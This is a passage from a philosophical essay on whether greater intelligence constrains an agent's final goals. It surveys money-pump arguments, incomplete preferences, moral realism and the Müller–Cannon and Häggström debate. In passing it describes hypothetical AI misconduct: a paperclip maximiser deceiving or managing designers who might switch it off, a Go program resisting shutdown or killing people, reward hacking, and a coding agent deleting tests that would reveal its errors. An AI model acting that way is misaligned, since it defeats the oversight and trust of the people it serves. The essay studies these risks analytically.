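This makes it harder to claim that a weak agent's goal is consistent and only its beliefs are confused. But Taylor links intelligence only to the form of an agent's preferences. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both get closer to satisfying the axioms as they got better at predicting and planning, without having to change what they maximise. Her argument is a reason to doubt that a brilliant agent could have wildly circular preferences about everything, but not that it could want paperclips.

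There is also some evidence against a simple link between intelligence and consistency. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who observed that humans violate the axioms in various ways while many other animals at least roughly satisfy them. This may be because an intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and forms preferences about them, and the more preferences it has, the more ways they can conflict. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips can more easily be consistent. A test of consistency would therefore tend to favour simple goals over complicated human ones unless it accounted for this difficulty.

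### Goods with no exchange rate

The most disputed axiom is completeness. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that people often regard two goods as impossible to compare, and that standard decision theory gives these people no guidance except to stop doing so. They think this is a good reason to revise the theory.

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each contain $10. If we add a dollar to one pot, they will prefer that one, so they were indifferent. Now suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, they may still have no preference, in which case they have a preferential gap.

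A trader might try to exploit the gap. The owner of an egg swaps it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. They then pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg, since they don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either. They end up with the egg they started with and one dollar less. But unlike the agent with the three drinks, they could have refused either swap without going against any of their preferences.

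Thornley therefore proposes a rule that agents with gaps in their preferences never choose an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. The owner who gave up the egg for the album will then keep the album when offered the egg minus a dollar. He argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

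To prove this, suppose an agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule forbids B, so the agent must take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A in the first place.

The rule makes the agent's choice depend on what it has already turned down. Gustafsson's arguments rely on the opposite assumption, that only the options still ahead should matter. To keep its tea without paying, the circular agent would have to stick to a plan and refuse a cocoa that it prefers, whereas the egg's owner only has to use memory to break a tie. I think this difference is why Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences is much more convincing than a similar defence of circular ones would be.

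His title refers to a broader claim. Many writers on AI have cited theorems as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley examines these theorems and finds that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, doesn't involve losses. A commenter on his post responded with a small theorem: if an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of swaps that returns it to its starting point makes it pay overall, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent without circular preferences may still not maximise expected utility. The commenter had also acknowledged that an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers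 had made a serious mistake.

Other critics argue that incomplete preferences harm an agent even if nobody can use them as a money pump. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth takes back an example he had used to defend such preferences, an agent that won't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. He now thinks such preferences do lead an agent to strategies that are worse by its own standards.

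For example, suppose two programs jointly run a steel mill, and each can veto any trade. One program's goal is to have more paperclips, and the other's is to have more staples. In one trade, the mill would gain ten boxes of paperclips and lose one box of staples. In another, it would gain ten boxes of staples and lose one box of paperclips. Each program vetoes the trade that sets back its own goal, so the mill gains nothing, though accepting both trades would have given it nine more boxes of each. The programs therefore have a reason to agree in advance on a policy for such trades. The more trades the policy covers, the more the mill will behave as if it had an exchange rate between paperclips and staples.

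In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument covers only a "myopic veto rule", which compares each offer with what the agent currently has. If the mill's programs knew that both offers were coming, they would know that refusing both was worse for each of them than accepting both, and they could avoid that outcome without agreeing on a general exchange rate. This is a good answer when the agent knows which offers to expect. When it doesn't, Thornley can fairly attribute a loss to ignorance, but real agents are nearly always ignorant of some future offers, so the pressure to settle on an exchange rate might be stronger in practice than his proof suggests.

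Thornley's proof relies on transitivity. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody finds that transitivity conflicts with incomplete preferences if the agent also accepts the Never Worse Principle, under which you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, the contents of the right box are no worse than those of the left, because adding a dollar to either the egg or the album doesn't make the agent prefer it to the other. By the principle, the agent shouldn't prefer the left box.

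But the left box with the dollar is clearly better than the left box without it. Without the dollar, the two boxes offer the same chances of the same things, so it seems the agent should be indifferent between them. Transitivity then requires it to prefer the left box with the dollar to the right box, which violates the principle. An agent with gaps could avoid the conflict by rejecting the principle and taking the dollar. This seems sensible to me, and Thornley's proof would still hold, but the principle looks hard to deny.

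Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness works as a prediction about AI systems, although he doesn't try to show this. Even if he is right, completeness would only require the agent to have some exchange rate between eggs and albums, or between human lives and paperclips, without determining what that rate is.

### Whether a capable agent would remove the circle

Bales doubts that a superintelligence with circular preferences would be certain to notice and fix them, because being safe from money pumps may be less useful than it appears. A money pump works only if there is a trader to exploit the agent. That trader would need to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to offer, and could often gain more by lying to the agent, threatening it, or knowing more than it does about the stock market. Instead of working to make its preferences consistent, the agent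 could spend that effort learning about the stock market.

Bales also points out that successful institutions can have circular preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and vote on three plans. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies continue to use majority votes despite strong competition, presumably because circular preferences rarely do much harm or because voting has other benefits. Bales thinks AI systems are more likely to become roughly consistent, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them, than perfectly consistent.

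Repairing the preferences also has a drawback. Suppose the agent with the three drinks, which prefers cocoa to tea, designs a successor with that preference reversed. The successor will pay to swap cocoa for tea, which the original agent considers a worse drink. Reversing either of the other preferences would cause the same problem, and consistency gives no reason to choose one over another.

Still, if any set of preferences can be called unintelligent, the circular agent's can, and the case against it is stronger than any that the earlier measures gave against the paperclip maximiser. The agent ends up with tea and less money when it could have had tea and more money, which it would itself prefer. We can see that something has gone wrong without judging which drinks are worth having.

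Circular preferences are defective only as a set, since each would be harmless without the others. In Gustafsson's version, the agent pays because it correctly predicts its own later choices, so the loss doesn't come from poor planning. An agent that couldn't look ahead would have refused the first offer if it preferred free tea to tea that cost a dollar. The damage may also be small. An agent whose preferences are circular only about drinks could still take over a steel industry, as long as it avoided offers of drinks.

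### Desires that justify one another

Some philosophers, such as Michael Smith, hold that a rational agent's desires must form a unified whole that the agent could justify, as well as avoiding conflict. Unrelated desires might satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms without meeting this standard. For example, an agent that cared about pain on some days and not others would need a reason for the difference. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reports that Smith sees no clear line between theories of rationality that only regulate how we reason and theories that also judge what we want.

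The paperclip maximiser scores extremely well on unity. It has one final goal, which applies everywhere and at all times, and all its other aims serve that goal. Most people's desires are much less unified. If unity were the only standard, the paperclip maximiser would be more rational than nearly everyone.

So any objection must come from the requirement of justification. If an agent can justify its desires by pointing to its other desires, a single final goal needs no support, because nothing in the agent counts against it. If the justification has to satisfy other people, or appeal to something worth wanting, the goal of making paperclips probably fails. But the test then includes a judgement about which final goals are good, which Bostrom's sense of intelligence leaves out.

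### From consistency to ethics

Petersen tries to get from consistency to ethical conduct without assuming that some goals are better than others. He begins by noting that most goals are vague. A machine told to maximise paperclips would need to know whether to count staples, clips too flimsy to use, and clips 20 nanometres long. The answers matter a great deal, because the metal in one 3-centimetre paperclip would make more than three billion billion 20-nanometre clips of the same proportions. Petersen thinks nobody could program all such details in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is.

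This leads to a puzzle that he associates with Hume. An agent needs a standard to learn that one final goal is better than another, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, still lists this among the main philosophical problems with getting AI systems to learn values. He proposes consistency as the standard, arguing that it is definite enough to guide the agent's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. People reason like this when they start with a vague wish to be happy and gradually work out what a happy life would contain.

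Petersen then extends consistency over time. An agent is inconsistent if it expects its later self to undo its plans, so its goals should fit with those of its future selves. For software that can copy and redesign itself, there may be no sharp difference between a future self and a separate successor. Bostrom suggested that it might be better to identify such agents by a continuing goal than by a body or a set of memories. Petersen adds that if the agent directs its successors towards its own goals, it must also see that its predecessors directed it towards theirs. Those predecessors include its human designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals grew out of other people's, with no sharp boundaries between them. By making all these goals fit together, the machine would end up reasoning about everyone's interests, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethics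 is.

The argument depends most on the step from caring about successors' goals to caring about predecessors' goals. A paperclip maximiser has an obvious reason to care what its successors want, because they will decide how many paperclips to make. Its designers' intentions can't affect the number in this way. The designers may still be able to switch the machine off or give it more steel, which gives it a reason to manage them but not to share their aims.

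The designers' wishes might also help the machine interpret its instructions, as Petersen suggests, because they would be good evidence of what the designers meant by "paperclip". But the machine needs this evidence only if it wants to do what they meant. If it wants to maximise whatever fits the description in its program, it can settle the unclear cases some other way, and its preferences can be consistent whether or not it counts the 20-nanometre clips.

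Bostrom's idea of a continuing goal doesn't solve this problem. If two agents belong to the same thread because they share goals, then a machine that wants paperclips and a designer who wants a profitable stationery business are on different threads. Petersen anticipates this objection and replies that while the machine is still working out its goal, there is no fact about which threads it shares. Even if that's true, the uncertainty gives the machine no reason to decide in the designers' favour, and it ends once the machine settles on a goal.

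We could build a machine to learn its goal from what people want. Bostrom describes a system that considers many possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one, according to a criterion its designers supply. Petersen regards this as a kind of reasoning towards consistency, and admits that it leaves open how to specify the criterion. If the criterion refers to human interests, the machine may well become ethical as it learns. The designers' choice of criterion would then explain its ethics, and an equally consistent machine with a different criterion could learn a different goal.

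Petersen doesn't claim that consistency is enough. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. He also allows that a goal might be simple enough to need no learning. If engineers precisely specified the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, and that goal were enough to produce a superintelligence, he says we would "still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Even that looks high to me because of the gap between predecessors and successors, at least for a machine whose goal is already definite. Such a machine can know exactly why its designers wanted paperclips, and want paperclips without sharing those reasons, without being inconsistent.

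## Whether intelligence includes judging final goals

A machine can have making paperclips as its only final goal and still be consistent. We can count that goal against its intelligence only if we think intelligence includes judging final goals as well as pursuing them. Philosophers disagreed about this long before there were computers. Hume thought that reason can tell us what is true and how to get what we want, but can't make us want anything by itself. In his view, someone who learns that a bridge is unsafe stays off it only because they already want to stay alive.

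Immanuel Kant, writing a few decades later, thought that reason could also tell us which ends to have. Suppose someone is tempted to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. Kant would have them ask whether everyone could act that way. If everyone did, nobody would believe such promises, and Kant thought this gave the borrower a reason to be honest whatever they wanted. As Müller and Cannon describe the dispute, Kant held that greater rationality brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and Hume denied this.

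Hume claimed that reason alone can't motivate action, and also that reason can't find fault with a final goal unless the goal rests on a false belief. A person could accept either claim and reject the other. Parfit invented an agent that doesn't care what happens to it on future Tuesdays to attack the second claim. People who expect a superintelligence to become moral by thinking usually have to attack the first as well.

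### The agent that ignores future Tuesdays

When Parfit's agent chooses the operation over the pinprick, he knows that he will be the one in pain and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. Parfit argues that the choice is still irrational, because the man prefers the worse of two pains and the day of the week is no reason to prefer it. Since the man's beliefs are true and his preferences are consistent, Parfit concludes that rationality must require something more.

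The argument works only if the agent's preferences are consistent, and they are consistent within each day but not across days. Say the operation causes 100 units of pain and the pinprick causes 1. On Monday the agent counts the operation as 0, so he will pay a dollar to swap the pinprick for the operation. On Tuesday morning he counts it as 100, so he will pay another dollar to swap back. He ends up with the pinprick he started with and two dollars less. His preferences fit a different utility function on each day. If he looked ahead on Monday, he could avoid the loss by refusing the first swap. He could instead make the booking impossible to cancel, but that would leave him in agony on Tuesday and unable to do anything about it.

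The philosopher Sharon Street answered Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes two ways she fills in the story. In one, the agent's preferences change at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. His earlier and later selves then conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday, and his indifference looks less like a strange attitude to his own pain and more like cruelty to somebody else.

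In Street's other version, the agent stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, so his preferences never change and nobody can exploit them by waiting. She argues that he seems much less irrational when we imagine this in detail. He would feel the pain calmly, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and might not suffer in the ordinary sense, in which case it is quite sensible for him to choose a Tuesday for an operation.

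*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that this agent doesn't really care what day it is, because his preferences follow a change in how pain feels. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could infer that it was Tuesday when pain stopped bothering him. The post tests for indifference to Tuesdays as such by having him choose between two sessions in a machine that controls his experiences. On Tuesday, the machine would give him intense suffering and make him believe it was Wednesday, so that his usual calm didn't help. On Wednesday, it would give him moderate suffering. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

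This seems right as a criticism of Street's example. It does less to show that choosing Tuesday would be a mistake, because the post relies on our finding the choice irrational once we remove the distractions. Explaining why it is irrational is harder. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that people commonly prefer their suffering to be in the past rather than the future, and that some ways of caring about time are acceptable by common sense and others are not, but that the distinction is surprisingly difficult to justify.

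The agent predicts and plans perfectly, so we can't reach Parfit's verdict by testing those abilities. We have to judge for ourselves what counts as a good reason. Someone can agree with Parfit, as most people would, and still doubt that more intelligence would change what the agent wants. Parfit's conclusion is about what it is rational to want, and it doesn't depend on everyone who is intelligent enough coming to want it.

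### If beliefs can move an agent

Bostrom avoids this dispute because his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. But he still has to consider whether becoming more intelligent would change what an agent wants. The philosopher John Danaher calls this challenge to the thesis the motivating belief objection, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 9*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The objection is that if some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then there are goals a superintelligence must have and others it can't have.

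If Hume was right, no belief motivates by itself and the objection fails. Bostrom has three replies in case Hume was wrong, one of which is that a strong standing desire could override such beliefs. Danaher expects a staunch moral realist to reject this reply on the grounds that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override everything else. A commenter on Danaher's post adds that we can only measure the strength of a motive against other motives. Saying that the desire for paperclips would always win therefore amounts to saying that motivating beliefs exist but are weak, which is very close to Hume's view.

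Danaher compares Bostrom's suggestion that an intelligent agent might never acquire true beliefs about morality with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument about evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, and a false belief might sometimes help more than a true one. Similarly, a machine might achieve its goals without having true beliefs about everything. Many philosophers dispute Plantinga's argument, and Danaher points out that engineers would presumably build AI systems to seek the truth. But Bostrom only has to show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs about morality, not that a superintelligence would be ignorant in general. Danaher finds this narrower claim harder to refute.

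Bostrom's remaining reply is that a powerful system might have such an alien design that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire, so a theory about how beliefs motivate people wouldn't apply to it. Danaher finds such a system hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as working like a belief. This is the weakest of the three replies, since any system that plans well must keep track of the state of the world and the changes it is trying to make, and those records look a good deal like beliefs and desires.

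Danaher is inclined to accept some version of the motivating belief objection. He still recommends acting as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the objection is uncertain and relying on it could do great harm if it is wrong.

### From moral truth to moral behaviour

Moral realists have the most to gain from the objection. Their argument runs as follows.

1. There are moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
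2. A sufficiently capable reasoner would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them, whatever other goals it had.
4. So a superintelligence would give up making paperclips if making paperclips was wrong or worthless.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) calls the combination of the first three steps the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute each step, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

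The LessWrong essay that doubts the orthogonality thesis defends the whole argument. It starts from the 85% credence in moral realism and raises it with a wager. According to the essay, nothing matters if realism is false, so we lose nothing by acting as if it were true. The essay gives the wager a 50% chance of succeeding, which halves the remaining 15%, and concludes that realism is 92.5% likely. But a wager can only give people a reason to act as though there were moral truths. It can't supply truths for a machine to discover, so the figure for the first step should stay at 85%.

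For the second step, the essay compares morality with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that there are no married bachelors. Nobody learns these things by observing physical objects, so a reasoner that can discover them should be able to discover moral truths too. The author sees planning as one part of a general ability to reason, and thinks it would be as odd for a superintelligence to reason badly only about morality as to reason badly only about black holes. On this view, our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant machine that rejects evolution, though we don't expect one to exist.

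A commenter on the essay replied that someone who denies a mathematical truth will eventually contradict themselves, whereas a false moral view can be consistent. The commenter pictured all possible sets of beliefs as a spider's web with many centres. Reasoning moves a thinker towards the nearest centre, where their beliefs are all consistent with each other, but only one centre is true, and nothing distinguishes it from the others. The essay's author answered that reasoning does more than make existing beliefs consistent, and can let us grasp deep truths for the first time.

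Even if that is so, a paperclip maximiser would need moral truths less than mathematical ones. Errors in its calculus would make its factories fail and leave it with fewer paperclips, but being wrong about whether paperclips are worth making would not affect production. Knowing what people believe about right and wrong would help it predict and deceive them, but it could learn this without finding out which of those beliefs are true.

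The philosopher Peter Railton offers a better reason to expect the two kinds of learning to go together. According to Dung, Railton suggests that the abilities to respond properly to evidence and to ethically relevant facts may have a common root, and he points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general problem-solving. This would make a superintelligence without moral understanding unlikely, but Dung objects that we still wouldn't know what a superintelligence would want.

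### Where discovery and motivation come apart

The argument depends most on the third step, but the LessWrong essay gives this step the least support. Its author thinks that a machine with a powerful urge to make paperclips would see, when it first experienced pleasure, that pleasure was more worth pursuing. People sometimes overcome disgust by reflecting on it, so a machine might overcome its urge the same way. But a person who does this usually has other desires to draw on, such as a wish to be fair. The paperclip maximiser has no other final goals, so if its urge weakened, we would still have to explain what caused the change.

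The essay also considers intelligent psychopaths, who seem to show that a person can be intelligent without caring about others. The author answers that no intelligent person is indifferent to their own suffering, so intelligence may at least ensure concern for oneself. However, everyone we know of, intelligent or not, descends from animals that survived by avoiding injury, so their shared dislike of pain may come from that history rather than from their intelligence.

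Some philosophers, called moral internalists, hold that moral judgements motivate by their nature. Strong internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. The usual objection is that there could be an amoralist, a person who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. An example would be a professor of ethics who publishes excellent papers and gives sound advice but feels no inclination to follow it.

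Dung points out that internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist. They say that when she calls killing wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement. She may be using the word in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Under strong internalism, a superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, but it wouldn't have sincerely meant what it said. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

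So internalism makes the third step easier by making the second harder. If an agent counts as having discovered a moral truth only if the truth motivates it, a machine could read every argument, answer every exam question correctly and still not have made the discovery. We would need a further reason to think that intelligence leads to motivating judgements. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that there is a similar gap even for a realist who thinks that we know many moral truths, because knowing as a matter of fact what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do.

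Expert opinion also gives little reason to think that moral realism and internalism are both true. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% favoured its denial. He adds that realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who hold both views may be well below what you would expect from the separate figures.

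A superintelligence that could only do what was right might still not spare us. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A machine acting on it would have strong reasons to convert all available matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. That would include human brains, which are very far from that arrangement. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests giving nearly all of the accessible universe to hedonium and keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals. But a machine that could only do what was right would have no motive to accept the compromise unless accepting it was right.

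### Does the argument about risk use two meanings of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon think that much of the worry about AI depends on moving between two meanings of "intelligence". The first premise of the argument they examine is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They believe that both premises are true if interpreted charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which is like that of a human mind but better at everything, and which they think includes reflecting on goals. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the premises use different meanings, the conclusion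 doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using instrumental intelligence throughout. Go programs already play better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. A program would become dangerous only if it could look beyond the game, notice that it needs electricity, and work out how to secure the supply. People look beyond the game all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may remember that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view like the general should also be able to ask whether its goals are any good.

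Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary Go program with superhuman planning skill. People who warn about AI expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that a bribe might secure a win, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first kind of conclusion but not the second.

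Häggström answers by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and coming to accept it. A superintelligence could consider anything a human could, including whether promises matter, but it wouldn't accept every claim it considered. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Häggström argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for the Go program, because its only utility is winning, and the number of wins stays the same in the example.

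That answer wrongly assumes that the program must understand moral words in terms of its own goal. A superintelligence would know that when people call an action bad, they don't mean that it loses games of Go. Häggström's later argument is stronger. He supposes that we define "negative utility" independently of the program's goal, for instance as breaking more of the Ten Commandments. The program could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still do it, because its goal is to win at Go, not to obey the Commandments.

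This also explains why the division isn't arbitrary. The program can think about both electricity and promises, but only a secure supply of electricity always leads to more wins. It will value promises only when keeping them helps it win. Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts that the program supposedly can't have includes the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. A program whose goal was to win at Go could well accept that, since conflicting goals would make it lose games.

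The other way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon list four things that could then keep a generally intelligent machine from giving up a bad goal, and Häggström discusses each in turn.

| Possible obstacle | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The machine can't reflect on its goals | No. It can do whatever humans can, by the definition of superintelligence |
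| It can reflect, but doesn't | It sometimes would, though nobody knows how often |
| It reflects, but never revises its goals | Mostly yes, except in special situations |
| It revises its goals, but doesn't act on the new ones | No. A machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

Most of the disagreement is about whether a machine would revise its final goal. Häggström says the machine needs a standard to compare goals. While it is still a paperclip maximiser, that standard is the number of paperclips, so if it considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will normally find that this would lead to fewer paperclips and decide against it. But he allows exceptions, such as a more powerful machine threatening to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser rewrites itself to care about ecosystems. In return, the more powerful machine would build and maintain a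 mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser would accept because this would lead to more paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which would be false if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. The reply is also weak because, if we redescribe an agent's goal every time it changes its mind, no final goal can change, and we learn nothing about machines from the claim that final goals are stable.

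Müller and Cannon say that all four obstacles conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But that fact shows only that some intelligent agents do so, while the orthogonality thesis requires that others needn't. Dung suggests that human final goals may be more like the drives to eat and breathe, which people don't revise. Dung also suggests that even if people do change their final goals, a machine might get its goals in a way unrelated to its reasoning.

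The charge of equivocation is therefore only partly right. If we define intelligence as skill at reaching goals and infer that it is compatible with any goal, we need a further argument to apply that result to a machine that can also do moral philosophy, because Bostrom's definition doesn't settle what such a machine would want. But the argument about risk can use a single meaning. Even if general intelligence includes being better than any human at ethical reasoning, a machine with that ability could still have a bad final goal, unless the ability to judge goals brings the motive to change them. Häggström goes further and suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, because every mental ability can serve some goal. He doesn't need this claim, and it doesn't follow, since an ability that can serve a goal may also be able to change it.

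Müller and Cannon consider two other ways to rescue the argument, but both seem to misdescribe the position they are meant to support. One is to say that any goal is as good as any other, which would leave a superintelligence nothing to discover. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism himself, but he argues about ethics almost every day. People can think a goal is terrible without thinking a machine would have to agree.

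The other way to rescue the argument is to suppose that the machine has moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But a machine that lacks moral motivation can still have other motivations. The paperclip maximiser, for example, is strongly motivated to make paperclips, and it is dangerous because of that goal.

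If we called an AI superintelligent only when it could revise bad goals, AIs that couldn't would be no less dangerous. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important areas, without being superintelligent. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, although they doubt that it would amount to the loss of control that others fear.

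Häggström concludes that if he is unsure whether the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, the possibility reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the tall order is true and the true morality protects people, and that the risk is otherwise 10%. The overall risk is then 8%. Moral realism would make a large difference only to someone nearly certain of every step.

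### Too clever to be so foolish

Pinker has ridiculed the idea of an AI brilliant enough to take over the world, yet so foolish that it would cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly objected that the usual stories imagine a machine with superhuman intelligence but no human common sense. Müller and Cannon mention that this puzzle, in which the same machine is both superintelligent and dumb, has been called the "singularity paradox".

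The complaint is right about some of the stories. If an owner tells a machine to make paperclips, and the machine's goal is to do what the owner means, then killing the owner for raw materials would be a gross misunderstanding. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to make that mistake, and Pinker and Mitchell are right that we shouldn't expect it from an extremely intelligent one.

Understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. A tax adviser may know exactly what a law was for and use that knowledge to find a way round it. Explaining the law's purpose again wouldn't change anything, because the adviser already understands it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise understand that its makers wanted only a modest number of paperclips. It would probably understand this better than they did, because it would need to predict when they might try to stop it.

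The makers may give the machine its goal before it can understand what they intend. Dung describes how this happens in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a reward that its designers define. Designers sometimes define the reward badly, and game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points without playing the game as intended. These systems show that skill at getting a reward can grow without bringing a system any closer to what its designers had in mind. They aren't examples of understanding the designers' intentions without caring about them, because they didn't understand their designers. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems. If only certain rewards worked, ability would indirectly limit which goals a system could have.

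### Intelligence or wisdom

Some people would include judging goals in the definition of intelligence. Müller and Cannon come close by treating reflection on goals as a mark of general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue more broadly that "intelligence" has always been a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. When we call behaviour intelligent, we are partly saying that it is desirable.

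Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgements throughout the definitions of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, while other definitions leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept values in definitions but want people to choose them openly and democratically.

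Their argument shows that testers' values affect which abilities count, but not that an intelligent agent must share those values. A tester may include making coffee in a test because people like coffee, but a machine can pass without caring whether anyone drinks it.

A test that marked final goals would need an answer key, and the test agents' marks would depend heavily on who wrote it. If agents only had to say which goals are worth having, the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser could both get full marks, since each could learn what the examiner wanted to hear and would say it if that helped it get steel. If agents also had to live by their answers, both maximisers would fail equally. The agent that ignores future Tuesdays would fail if Parfit marked the test, but might pass if Street did. The examiner could tell the agent with circular preferences to drop one of them, but would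 have to decide which drink was best. The mark for the agent that wants to cease existing would depend on whether the examiner thought its life was worth continuing. Unlike a test of planning, such a test would rank goals, but the ranking would come from the examiner's ethics, so it couldn't serve as independent evidence that a superintelligence would share them.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes keeping "intelligence" for skill at pursuing goals and using "wisdom" for asking whether a goal should be pursued at all. He defines a wise AI system as one that, before acting, openly settles how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses would be irreversible. In his terms, a patient with back pain who keeps taking painkillers is intelligent but unwise, because they get quick relief but may ruin their back. So is a coding agent that, when told to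 clean up a project, deletes the tests that would have revealed its errors.

Chang considers the objection that enough intelligence would amount to wisdom, which is a good objection to his examples. The patient presumably wants a healthy back as well as relief, so a better planner with the same goals would see a doctor. A paperclip maximiser would also look very far ahead and take great care to avoid losses it couldn't undo, because a ruined steel supply would mean fewer paperclips forever. Of Chang's three requirements, only the one about whose interests count clearly involves something that better planning wouldn't provide.

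In reply, Chang argues that working harder at a fixed goal never gives a system the authority to question that goal. He also argues that intelligence can't imply wisdom, because then the orthogonality thesis would be false. This assumes that the thesis is true, which his opponents deny. His practical proposal doesn't depend on winning the argument. He would add a separate layer to AI systems that checks their goals before they act, under rules that people can revise, and he says that wisdom must be "installed, not deduced". The people who wrote the rules would decide beforehand which goals were worth pursuing, so the system wouldn't have to discover this itself.

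## Whether a goal survives learning, self-change and competition

Giving a machine a goal achieves little if the goal changes as the machine learns, rewrites itself or competes with other machines. The measures above score an agent with whatever goal it has at the time of the test. Someone could accept that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser might exist briefly and still doubt that it would have the same goal a thousand years later. This doubt depends on whether becoming or staying intelligent changes an agent's goals, not on whether paperclips are worth making.

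### Exceptions that defenders accept

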